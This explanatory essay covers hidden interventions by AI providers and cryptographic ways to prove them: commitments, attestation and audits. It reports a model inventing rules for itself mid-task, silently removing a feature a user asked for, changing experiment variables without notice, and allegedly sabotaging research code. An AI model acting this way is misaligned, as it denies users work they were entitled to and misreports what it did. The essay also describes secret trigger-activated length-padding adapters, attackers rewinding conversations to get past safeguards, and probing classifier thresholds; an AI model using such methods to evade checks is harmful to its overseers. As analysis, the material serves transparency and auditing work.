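# Proving Hidden AI Interventions Without Revealing Them: Commitments, Categories, Attestation and Audits

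## What do AI providers change without the user seeing it, and why keep it secret?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. Most people use one by typing a request into an app or having their own software send it through an API (a programming interface). A company, called the provider, runs the model on its computers and returns an answer. The provider can add words to the request, screen it, send it to a different model or alter the model's computation, and the user sees only the text that comes back.

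A hidden intervention is a change that an AI provider makes without showing the user. Many are routine, such as a line giving the model today's date. Some protect the public, such as a filter that blocks instructions for growing a pathogen. Others serve the provider at the user's expense. From outside, they can look identical. Cryptographers have long had ways to prove a fact about a secret without revealing the secret, so a provider might be able to prove what it did to a request while keeping its prompts and filters private. How far that can work depends on what providers do to requests and which parts they have good reason to hide.

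### From the keyboard to the answer

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a chatbot's handling of a query into four stages. The provider's software parses the query, combines it with instructions and earlier messages to form the model's full input, converts that input into numbers, and generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The paper studies fraud by providers that charge by the token and so earn more when answers run long. It presents five attacks that lengthen answers from different points in this process, and an honest safeguard would enter at the same points.

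A model's input usually begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions from the provider that sets things like the date, the tone and the subjects to decline. System prompts are the most common form of injected text, meaning any words the provider adds to the model's input beyond what the user wrote. Some of this text is public. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives the core prompt for its Claude apps, but only the version that some chats use when web search is off, and Anthropic acknowledges there that other chats use versions it does not publish. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about its rules for ending abusive conversations. The answer included a procedure that is not in the published prompt. According to the model, the rules were in extra blocks added to its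 input depending on which features are on, such as memory or file creation. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence because models make things up, but this procedure was specific enough that it must have come from either a hidden block or training.

In August 2025, users found that OpenAI was adding a hidden system prompt to GPT-5 requests made through the API, even when developers supplied their own. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) describes a test anyone could repeat. Willison sent the model only the words "current date" through the API and got back the right date. A model has no clock, so the date must have been added to its input. When he supplied a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it returned the right date in French, which showed that his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like the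 full text. It included a statement that the model was running behind an API and set a default wordiness of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the wording, but he found similar text in earlier leaks from ChatGPT, and GPT-5 answered "about 3/10" when he asked about its wordiness setting. The extracted text contains nothing sinister, but Willison objected that OpenAI had not documented it, because developers need to know everything that goes into the model.

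A conditional reminder is text that the provider injects only when some condition holds, for example when a conversation grows very long or touches a sensitive subject. Claude's published prompts contain a section called "anthropic_reminders", which *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, by jsynowiec, lists among the parts that Anthropic has left unchanged since introducing them. Anyone can therefore learn that reminders exist, but the student can't tell from the published prompts whether one was added to her own conversation.

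Before the model answers, the request may also go through a safety classifier. This is a separate model, or a small probe attached to the main model's internal activity, that scores a request or an answer and triggers some action when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers on the Fable models run on every request and cover everything that enters the model, including files, search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. If the student attached a colleague's code to her question, for example, that code could set off the classifier.

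A provider can switch a flagged request to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that did this for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics". In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder pointed out that users got no notice otherwise, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the switching off. If OpenAI had sent flagged messages to a weaker model and told the user each time, that would have been a visible fallback.

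The remaining methods don't change the text of the request. Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, called its activation, which each layer updates. Researchers can find directions in this space of numbers that correspond to a trait, for instance by taking the average activation on texts that show the trait and subtracting the average on texts that don't. The result is a steering vector. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *v* is the vector, the provider replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets how far the model's output moves toward the trait, or away from it when α is negative. In a related technique, Chen and colleagues learned a sequence of vectors that lengthens answers and appended it to the input after the text had been converted to numbers. Those vectors need not correspond to any words, so a provider could show a user every word of the prompt without revealing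 this intervention.

A provider can also change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, without keeping a second full copy of the model. It can do this with a weight adapter, which is a compact correction to those numbers. In the usual form, LoRA, the provider leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, so that selected requests run on *W* + *BA* and all others on *W*. Such methods are called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained an adapter that made the model give long answers only when the provider appended a secret trigger to the request.

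Each of the five attacks raised the average length of answers to more than 10.2 times normal on all four models tested, while task accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. A customer who received a correct, thorough answer would have no reason to suspect an attack.

The output filter comes last. It is a classifier that scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes one that stops an answer partway and returns "refusal" as the reason, so software can at least detect the interruption.

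Requests can also be changed before they reach the provider. Many developers reach models through gateways, services that pass requests on to several providers, and even a perfect proof from a provider would cover only the request it received. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) documents a proxy that turned off the safety filters of Google's Gemini without logging the change, and a gateway that sent requests to a different provider after an error while reporting success. By mid-October 2026, the software's maintainers had fixed seven of the 26 problems the researchers had reported publicly.

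### Claude Fable 5 and the silent safeguard

The best documented hidden intervention lasted about two days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but adds safeguards for general use. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed three areas that the new classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. It expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

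The launch post left out a fourth area, which appeared in the system card, the 319-page document of safety tests that accompanied the model (on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Anthropic later rewrote the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, preserves the original. The passage covered "frontier LLM development" and gave three examples: building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest phase of a model's training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of specialised chips. Fable 5 would keep answering in this area, with no fallback and no notice, but the safeguards would limit how useful its answers were through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)", which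 mean injected text, altered activations and altered weights. Anthropic had announced silent degradation, which is making answers less useful on chosen subjects without telling the user.

Anthropic estimated the effect at about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and expected the model's behaviour to change very little outside the targeted work. Outsiders could not check these estimates, and the affected organizations could not find out that they were affected.

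Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still gives two reasons for the restriction itself. The company worried about speeding up developers whose models would carry similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service also already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but terms mainly restrain people who intend to follow them, while a technical limit also restricts those who don't. A later section describes the silent version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress, but that the launched version showed no increase in these.

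The reaction was fast and came from people who seldom agree. Goldman (2026) collected much of it for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" and thought the episode strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety talk to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

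Critics make two separate complaints, one about the restriction and one about the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card posted on the LessWrong forum, accepts that Anthropic may refuse to help competitors build frontier models and treats the secrecy as the serious mistake. Howard objects to the restriction itself, and that objection would stand even if every restricted request came with a notice.

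Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to make it visible to users. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to Maxwell Zeff of WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and a longer explanation for developers. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal. The system card's changelog lists the new policy under 11 June. Willison welcomed the change but said he would rather see Anthropic drop the whole category.

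In its explanation for developers, Anthropic also gave its reason for having chosen invisibility. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote, and robustness takes time. Invisible safeguards could be aimed more narrowly, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake). Presumably, hiding a classifier allows it to be narrower because people who can see exactly when it fires can look for requests that fall just outside its boundary, which forces the provider to draw the boundary wide and catch many harmless requests. Anthropic's next statement fits this reading, since it told Goldman to expect more false positives while it refined the visible classifiers.

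As of December 2026, the visible arrangement is still in place. A request to a Fable model that touches on frontier LLM development goes to Claude Opus 5. A notice explains the switch, a label on the answer names the model that wrote it, and Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks. On the API, a refusal includes a category label, which helps honest developers but also gives dishonest ones some information.

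### What secrecy protects

The security argument for secrecy is that attackers can use visible flags to learn which attempts failed and improve on them. Few people dispute this, but it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's first policy used visible flags for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attacker could do the most harm, and silent safeguards for competing AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this puzzle but doesn't resolve it. Anthropic's explanation suggests that silence made up for the time it would have taken to build a classifier robust enough to be visible. That would justify keeping a new safeguard secret for a while, but hardly permanently.

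It is also unclear how well secrecy works against a capable opponent. One reader who commented on the essay expected a Chinese lab to spend a few hours learning the pattern and then treat degraded answers as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the undegraded model's work has nothing to compare against. Neither offered a measurement. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a different approach, in which the attacker still sees each result. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic now charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, including refusals over biology and frontier LLM development.

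The other argument for secrecy is commercial. System prompts take effort to write and tune, and Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that they are commonly seen as a chatbot's "secret sauce", which companies guard closely. This argument is only moderately strong for system prompts, since Anthropic publishes its core prompts and users keep extracting other companies'. It is stronger for classifiers, because their training examples and thresholds would show people what gets through.

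Published wording also lets readers draw conclusions about the company. When Anthropic added a long passage on song lyrics to Claude's prompt, Willison immediately linked it to a lawsuit by two music publishers that had made the news a few days before. A company's lawyers may well prefer that nobody could make that connection, which is understandable but has little to do with protecting the public. Secrecy as a general practice hides good and bad motives alike. Chen and colleagues tested 15 commercial services for signs that the provider was padding answers to raise the bill, and seven showed the pattern. Their test infers padding from how answer lengths change after a further request for length, so it doesn't establish intent, and a provider with an honest reason for unusually long answers would find it just as hard to prove that reason.

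### What disclosure would give users and evaluators

Users are the main source of information about a classifier's mistakes, but they can't report interventions they can't see, a point the essay on Fable's safeguards emphasizes. Anthropic's earlier filters often fired on harmless requests, users complained, and the filters improved. With a silent filter, the company loses both the reports and the pressure to act on them, and the filter can cover more requests over the months without anyone outside being sure that it has. In a comment under the essay, a user described having Fable 5 check suspect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint, after the reversal, when the conversation switched to Opus 4.8. The work remained good, and the user admitted that they wouldn't have detected the switch without the notice.

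Under the first policy, a poor answer to the student with the crashing program could have meant that the model didn't know, that she had worded her question badly, or that a classifier had mistaken her for a rival laboratory. Her project almost certainly fell outside Anthropic's target, but neither she nor anyone else working near the boundary could rule out the classifier. Several safety researchers told the essay's writer that they hesitated to use Fable for this reason. The doubt therefore extended well beyond the 0.03% of traffic in which Anthropic meant to intervene.

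The difficulty is worse for people who measure models professionally, because their job includes separating a model's limits from a safeguard's effects. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks at the command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5, which has the same weights, scored 84.3%. Anthropic attributes Fable's lower scores on certain benchmarks to the safeguards, including fallback to Opus 4.8. Readers can make sense of the gap because Anthropic discloses the fallback. According to UK AISI's documentation, the British government institute's testing software records a classifier's refusal and its category in the results, so testers can count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a hidden steering vector had made the code worse, testers would have seen only a lower score.

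Hidden prompts can even hurt an honest provider. Outside auditors sometimes test whether a service runs the model it advertises by statistically comparing many of its answers with those from a trusted copy. A system prompt that the auditor doesn't know about changes the wording of the answers, which can make it look as if the provider had swapped the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts of the kind providers use to models that had not been swapped, then ran two established text-based tests. One wrongly reported a substitution in 67% of cases and the other in 53%. Their own test looks at which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well. System prompts affect that choice much less, and the test's false-alarm rate was 7%, which is still too high to justify accusing a company of fraud. A provider that could prove which prompt it had added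 would not depend on the auditor's choice of test.

The broadest argument for disclosure is that hidden interventions can undermine a provider's public promises. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that asks it to do its best for the user or make clear where it is falling short. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, observes that the silent safeguard plausibly worked against this commitment without any change to the constitution or the training, because it acted while the model was running. The same machinery could make a model less honest on one subject, partial to one government, or different for members of one political party, and a company could switch it on and off within hours. Forethought doesn't allege that anyone has done this, but argues that outsiders would find it very hard to know if they had. It proposes pledges and, in time, outside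 verification.

The arguments for disclosure and secrecy conflict less than the dispute over Fable suggests. Users and evaluators mostly want to know that an intervention happened, what general kind it was, and that there were no others. Providers mostly want to protect the wording of prompts and the inner workings of classifiers. The two sides conflict directly over whether to reveal that a safeguard fired, because doing so informs innocent users but also gives attackers a signal they can use. Cryptography can't settle that question, so the provider has to decide whether to tell users. For the rest, tools exist that can prove a claim about an intervention without revealing the protected details.

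### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma in a system prompt gives one that looks unrelated. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who holds the hash of a prompt can recognise that exact prompt later. However, a hash alone does not reliably hide its input, because anyone who suspects that a prompt is one of a thousand likely texts can hash them all and compare.

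A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a particular key. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A provider that signs a record of how it handled a request cannot easily disown that record later. But the signature doesn't make the record true, since a provider can also sign a false one.

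A commitment works like a sealed envelope. To commit to a secret text *m*, the provider picks a long random value *r*, called a salt, and publishes *C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of the two joined together. *C* hides the text because nobody can guess *r*, so hashing a thousand likely prompts no longer works. *C* also binds the provider to the text it chose, since nobody can find a second pair with the same hash. The provider can later open the commitment by revealing *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *C*. A match shows that the text existed when the provider published *C*, but not that the provider ever gave it to the model.

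A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For instance, a provider might prove that it knows a text that matches a given commitment and doesn't name any political party, without showing the text. An honest prover can always convince the checker, while a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of success. In principle, the proof can cover a whole computation, such as showing that a committed classifier scored a particular request above the threshold. Such proofs about machine-learning models are called zkML. They require a lot of computation for large models, because the prover has to account for the arithmetic inside the model.

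Another approach is to run the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement containing the hash of the loaded code. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A user who knows which hash to expect can then check which program handled a request, with far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof requires. But the user has to trust that the manufacturer built the isolation properly and that nobody with physical access to the machine has broken it.

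## What exactly would a provider have to prove?

Before a provider can use any of these tools, it has to settle on an exact statement to prove. "We handled your request properly" is too vague for a hash, a proof or a chip to confirm. People who ask for evidence about a hidden intervention usually want some mix of six claims:

1. Identity: the hidden text or classifier is the one the provider fixed at an earlier date.
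2. Execution: the provider used it on this request.
3. Trigger: a classifier for a particular category, such as chemistry, fired.
4. Property: the hidden text meets a public condition, such as a length limit or membership of a registered list.
5. Equal treatment: the same rule applies to all users.
6. Absence: the provider changed nothing else.

These claims are easy to confuse. A company that has proved only identity could truthfully advertise "cryptographically verified safeguards", and many users would take that to mean nothing else had happened to their requests.

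### The claims applied to one reminder

Suppose a chemistry teacher asks a chatbot how to store concentrated nitric acid in a school laboratory. A chemistry classifier flags the request, and the provider adds a 60-word reminder to the model's input, telling it to help with safe handling but not with making explosives. The teacher sees only the answer, which is oddly guarded. (The case is invented.)

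The provider could publish a commitment to the reminder in March and open it when the teacher complains in May. She would learn that the text existed in March and that the provider hadn't softened it after her complaint. The date matters because providers can revise hidden text in minutes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces a week of edits to a prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, on 12 July it added a similar one, and on 15 July it changed the prompt again. Someone who got a strange answer that week would want to know which version the model had received.

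A commitment can't settle that, because it doesn't prove which text was actually used. The provider might commit to a mild reminder and inject a harsher one. To rule this out, the provider has to link the committed text to the teacher's request and the answer she got.

She would also like to know that a chemistry classifier fired, rather than, say, a rule that gives guarded answers to people on the free plan. This trigger claim is of little use without identity, because a provider that could choose its classifier after reading her question could easily produce one that flags the words "nitric acid". The provider therefore also has to commit to the classifier beforehand. Even then, she learns only that the classifier fired, and it may well have been wrong to do so.

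Property claims vary greatly in value. The provider could prove that the reminder has at most 60 words without showing it, but a reminder that short could still contain an instruction to recommend the wrong container. Proof that the reminder is one of forty texts an outside auditor has read would reassure the teacher far more, if she trusts the auditor.

A provider can apply the same rule to everyone and still treat identical requests differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams whose legitimate work runs into the safeguards can apply for adjusted ones through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A verified biologist and an unverified one can therefore get different treatment for the same request, and few people would call that unfair. The provider would need to prove that its rule depends only on the request and on a published list of statuses,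 such as "verified life scientist", and never on the user's employer or politics. Evidence about the teacher's request alone can't show this, because the claim also covers everyone else's requests.

Finally, absence would mean that the provider added no second reminder, no steering vector and no weight adapter, and did not switch to a cheaper model.

### The statement in symbols

A proof needs these claims as exact conditions. Some of the values in them are public, at least to the person checking:

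- *x*, the request
- *y*, the answer
- *c*, the category
- *C*, the commitment

Others stay secret:

- *m*, the injected text
- *w*, the classifier's weights, including its thresholds
- *r*, the salt
- *z*, the complete input that reached the model

The provider claims to know secret values for which all of the following hold:

- *C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m* ‖ *w*) (identity)
- *D*(*w*, *x*) = *c* (trigger)
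- *P*(*m*) = 1 (property)
- *z* contains *x* and *m*, and *y* = *M*(*z*, *s*) (execution)

As before, *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins values. *D* runs the classifier on the request and returns a category, or "none". *P* is the public test, which returns 1 if the text passes. *M* is the model, and *s* is the random seed that determines which token it picks when several are plausible. The formulas don't include dates, so the checker also has to know that the provider published *C* before the request arrived.

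Every claim in the proof has to be about the same *m*. Otherwise the provider could prove that one text is short, that it committed to a second and that it injected a third.

Because most leading companies keep their models' weights secret, the provider also has to commit to the weights of *M*. Otherwise it could call any program that produces *y* "the model". If the provider could choose the seed *s* freely, it could generate a hundred answers, send the worst one and still satisfy the last condition. One remedy is to compute *s* from a hash of the request and a secret value that the provider committed to in advance. Proving the execution condition in zero knowledge also takes far more computation than proving the others.

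Equal treatment requires changing the trigger condition to *D*(*w*, *x*, *a*) = *c*, where *a* is the user's status from the published list. Everyone must also see the same *C*. If the provider could show the teacher one commitment and her colleague another, each would hold a valid proof about a different rule.

### Why absence is the hardest claim

In theory, proving absence seems to require only a small change to the proof of execution. The provider proves that *z* = *p* ‖ *x* ‖ *m*, where *p* is its published system prompt, rather than only that *z* contains *x* and *m*. This rules out a second reminder. The condition *y* = *M*(*z*, *s*) also rules out any steering vector or adapter that changed the answer, because *M* has fixed, committed weights and would have produced a different answer without it.

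But a proof covers only the computation inside its stated boundary, which here begins at *x* and ends at *y*. If the provider's app rewrote the teacher's question before the proving software received it, the proof would be about the rewritten question. She could compare *x* with her own copy, but in the provider's app, the provider's own software would make the comparison. If an output filter trimmed the answer afterwards, *y* would be the untrimmed version. Files, search results and stored memory also enter the model's input, so a full account of *z* has to include where each piece came from. *M* may also have a weakness that the provider put there during training, and the proof would show only that the provider ran that model faithfully.

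To prove that an intervention happened, a provider needs evidence of one event. To prove that none happened, the provider and the user must first agree on a complete list of the places where one could have occurred, and the provider must then account for each. The user doesn't know the provider's system, so they would have trouble noticing that the list is missing an entry.

Outsiders can test the service themselves, but finding no difference from the advertised model proves very little. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies the related problem of a provider that advertises one model and secretly serves another. In its notation, the honest case is *P*<sub>actual</sub>(*y*|*x*) = *P*<sub>spec</sub>(*y*|*x*), meaning that for the requests being tested, the service gives each possible answer with the same probability as the advertised model. If an auditor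 compares the service with a trusted copy of that model and finds a difference, that is evidence of a switch or of a hidden system prompt.

Cai and colleagues found that a cheating provider has several effective ways to avoid detection. It can serve a quantised copy of the model, which stores the weights less precisely and costs less to run. The researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version, but these identified the version correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different companies' models apart with about 98% accuracy. A provider can also substitute only some of the answers. When 20% were replaced, a standard statistical test did no better than chance. A provider can also recognise the questions that auditors tend to ask and send only those to the real model.

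Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, even with the randomness turned off. Across 100 queries, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The best signal was the probability the model gave to each token, but the auditor needs a reference copy, and the provider can stop reporting these numbers.

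A rare intervention is even harder to find. Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5's silent safeguard was 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor who sent 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic would have had about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9997<sup>1000</sup>) of triggering it at least once. Someone who guessed which subject triggered it could send requests about that subject, but only Anthropic could supply an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison.

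### The dispute over Claude and users' code

In late November 2026 Anthropic had to make an absence claim in public, with little to support it except its word. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who says he was once an Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine-learning research. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) puts the post at nearly 3 million views. Other complaints followed. A developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models he had built, one with Claude and one with Google's Gemini Neon. The Gemini version had taken a sixth of the training steps, and he said that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched".

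Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied to Schirano the next day that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time", as quoted by Pearl (2026) in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Arbus added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. Anthropic had already disclosed this on 9 November in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). There it listed two affected areas, improving the design of language models and optimising kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips), and put the model at about the level of Opus 5.5 in both. It also said it had not altered related skills, such as ordinary machine-learning research, in training or at serving time.

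A proof would have the same kind of boundary as Arbus's "at serving time". If Anthropic had been able to attach a flawless absence proof to every answer, the proofs would have confirmed Arbus's sentence, but they would not have covered the limits set in training, because those are part of *M*. A user whose kernel code came out slow would still have had to decide whether the cause was the disclosed limit, an undisclosed one or an ordinary mistake.

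On 27 November Arbus posted a longer denial, which offered another explanation for some of the reports. This was what Anthropic calls "overcaution", where Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and then keeps following them. Pearl describes a possible example from Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company and wanted filters for race and IQ. By his account, Claude agreed to add the race policy, then removed it because of a rule it had made up and didn't report the change.

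A proof would have been more useful here. During a long task, a model's notes to itself become part of its next input. A receipt, a signed record returned with each answer, could list the origin of every piece of *z* without revealing the provider's wording. Kozloski could then have checked whether the rule came from Anthropic or Claude.

The accusers had no better evidence than Anthropic did. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, had seen only screenshots and anecdotes, with no full records or repeatable experiments. He had a similar experience when Claude took an offhand remark as an instruction and silently changed several variables in his next experiment. He had the same trouble with GPT and GLM models, and says it happens even with models that have had their guardrails removed, so a plan by Anthropic isn't needed to explain it. Some users had pressed Claude until it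 admitted a mistake, but Breunig points out that a model will apologise to an angry user even for good work. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the gap in one experiment by Xinya Du shrank to a statistically insignificant 7% after corrections.

On this evidence the charge of deliberate sabotage looks weak, but Anthropic couldn't show that it was false, and its silent safeguard in June had given people a reason not to take its word. Screenshots of the original Fable 5 system card were circulating again, and Arbus had to explain that they were out of date. Dated commitments to each version of the safeguard would at least have helped prove this.

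### Who might cheat

The provider is the most obvious party to distrust, because it runs the machines and writes the records. It can commit to one text and use another, or swap the model.

A reseller, such as a gateway, can do most of the same things without the provider knowing. Even an honest reseller usually adds instructions. If the provider signs a receipt for the request it received, the user can detect the reseller's changes by comparing the receipt with what she sent, but only if the reseller passes the receipt on intact.

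An insider is an employee who can change a prompt or a threshold without permission. When Grok adopted racist personas in July 2025, xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt, as Neumann and colleagues recount. Commitments protect an honest company because the altered prompt no longer matches the published hash, but they fail if the same employee can publish new commitments. A company can also blame an insider for a change that its managers approved, so commitments would have made xAI's explanation easier to check.

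An attacker posing as a user can learn from proof that a safeguard was triggered, just as they can from a visible flag. In one of Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and it restarted or rewound the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. An attacker posing as a user can also forge a screenshot to accuse the provider of something it didn't do. Signed receipts make such false accusations much harder, which gives honest providers their own reason to issue them.

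### Who could check

Users are best placed to check execution and trigger claims, because they have their own requests and answers. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people and found that they overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. Very few of them would verify a hash by hand, so software would have to do it, preferably software the provider didn't write.

The public sees only what the provider publishes. People can use it to check that everyone has the same commitments and that the provider hasn't quietly removed old ones, but they can't tell whether a committed reminder is sensible.

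That requires someone to read it. An auditor can do so under a confidentiality agreement, examine the classifier and judge whether the list of places where an intervention could occur is complete. But the provider decides what the auditor sees and how long the evidence is kept. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it would keep traffic for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases.

A court can order a provider to open a commitment, but the order would probably come months or years after the event. By then the provider may have lost the salt, and without it nobody can open the commitment. A judge could hold the loss against the provider, but would still not know what the reminder contained.

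## What does naming the category tell the user, and what does it give away?

The chemistry teacher's provider could tell her only that a chemistry safeguard had affected her answer. This is category disclosure, in which the user learns the kind of intervention but not its content. It is a trigger claim without a proof, so she has to trust the provider. But it is easy to implement, and the large providers already do some version of it.

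### What providers disclose now

Since June 2026 Anthropic's API has attached a category to most refusals by its classifiers. Anthropic documents five labels:

- "cyber", for help with malware or exploits
- "bio", for dangerous laboratory methods and the like
- "frontier_llm", for help with building competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
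- "general_harms", for any other area of the usage policy

The category can also be empty. The label comes with a one-sentence explanation, but this adds little. In an example from AWS, which offers Claude through its cloud service, the explanation is that the request "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". If the developer has set up a fallback, the response also includes the names of the model that declined and the model that took over.

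The developer learns that a classifier stopped the request, roughly why, and which model wrote the answer, but doesn't see the score, the threshold or the words that triggered the classifier. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Because no classifier declined those requests, the answers have no category and no marker of the switch, so the developer has to check the model's name and the usage records instead.

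Users won't get more detail by asking the chatbot. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published system prompt for one of the fallback models, tells Claude only that a safeguard may have redirected the user from a Fable model, and supplies a general quotation about safeguards to give to confused users.

Anthropic discloses much less about its conditional reminders. The Opus 5 prompt, dated 9 November, lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same list. Anthropic explains only long_conversation_reminder, which it appends to the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions in long chats, and gives just the names of the others. "ip_reminder" presumably concerns intellectual property, but "system_warning" could be almost anything.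 The list is also the same for everybody, so the teacher can't use it to find out whether one of the six was added to her conversation.

In the same passage, Anthropic promises never to send reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions or ask it to act against its values. That is a property claim, and for now users have to take Anthropic's word for it. Publishing the names also has a small drawback, because a user can type a fake reminder under a real name. Anthropic warns Claude there to be cautious with text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the company. Changes to the list would be noticed soon, since Willison runs a program that checks the published prompts once a day and records the differences.

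Commercial content filters return far more than a category name. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter that checks for four kinds of harm: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each, it returns a rating for how likely the text is to be harmful, another for how severe the harm would be, and the scores behind both ratings. Google says the scores are rounded to one decimal place, but its sample output contains figures like 0.95422274. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a similar scheme, which gives a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and shows whether the filter acted. Developers can get these annotations even for text that the filter let through.

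This much detail makes sense because developers choose the thresholds for many of these filters. A company that runs a children's game wants to know how close a sentence came to being blocked, and it has no reason to trick its own filter. For filters that developers can't adjust, Google returns only the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT, which usually means child sexual abuse material. Google's *Safety settings* documents another way of calling the Gemini models that gives even less detail. A blocked request returns an error with one of four codes, and the code "safety" does not distinguish hate speech from dangerous content.

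Some of OpenAI's warnings apply to a user's recent activity as a whole. According to OpenAI, a user may see the message "your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", or the same message about biological safety. The user learns the subject and that there was more than one flag, but not which conversations were flagged.

### How much a label gives away

Information theory measures a leak in bits. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If they already expected one answer, they learn less on average. For a flag that fires with probability *p*, the average is

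*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Take Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5's silent safeguard, 0.03% of traffic, as the share of requests that a classifier flags. Then *p* is 0.0003, and

*H*(0.0003) = 0.0003 × 11.70 + 0.9997 × 0.00043 ≈ 0.004 bits

A flag on an ordinary request would therefore give away almost nothing, because nearly everyone already knows that it won't fire. But if an attacker writes a request so close to the threshold that it has an even chance of being caught, *p* is 0.5 and the flag gives away one bit, about 250 times as much as on an ordinary request.

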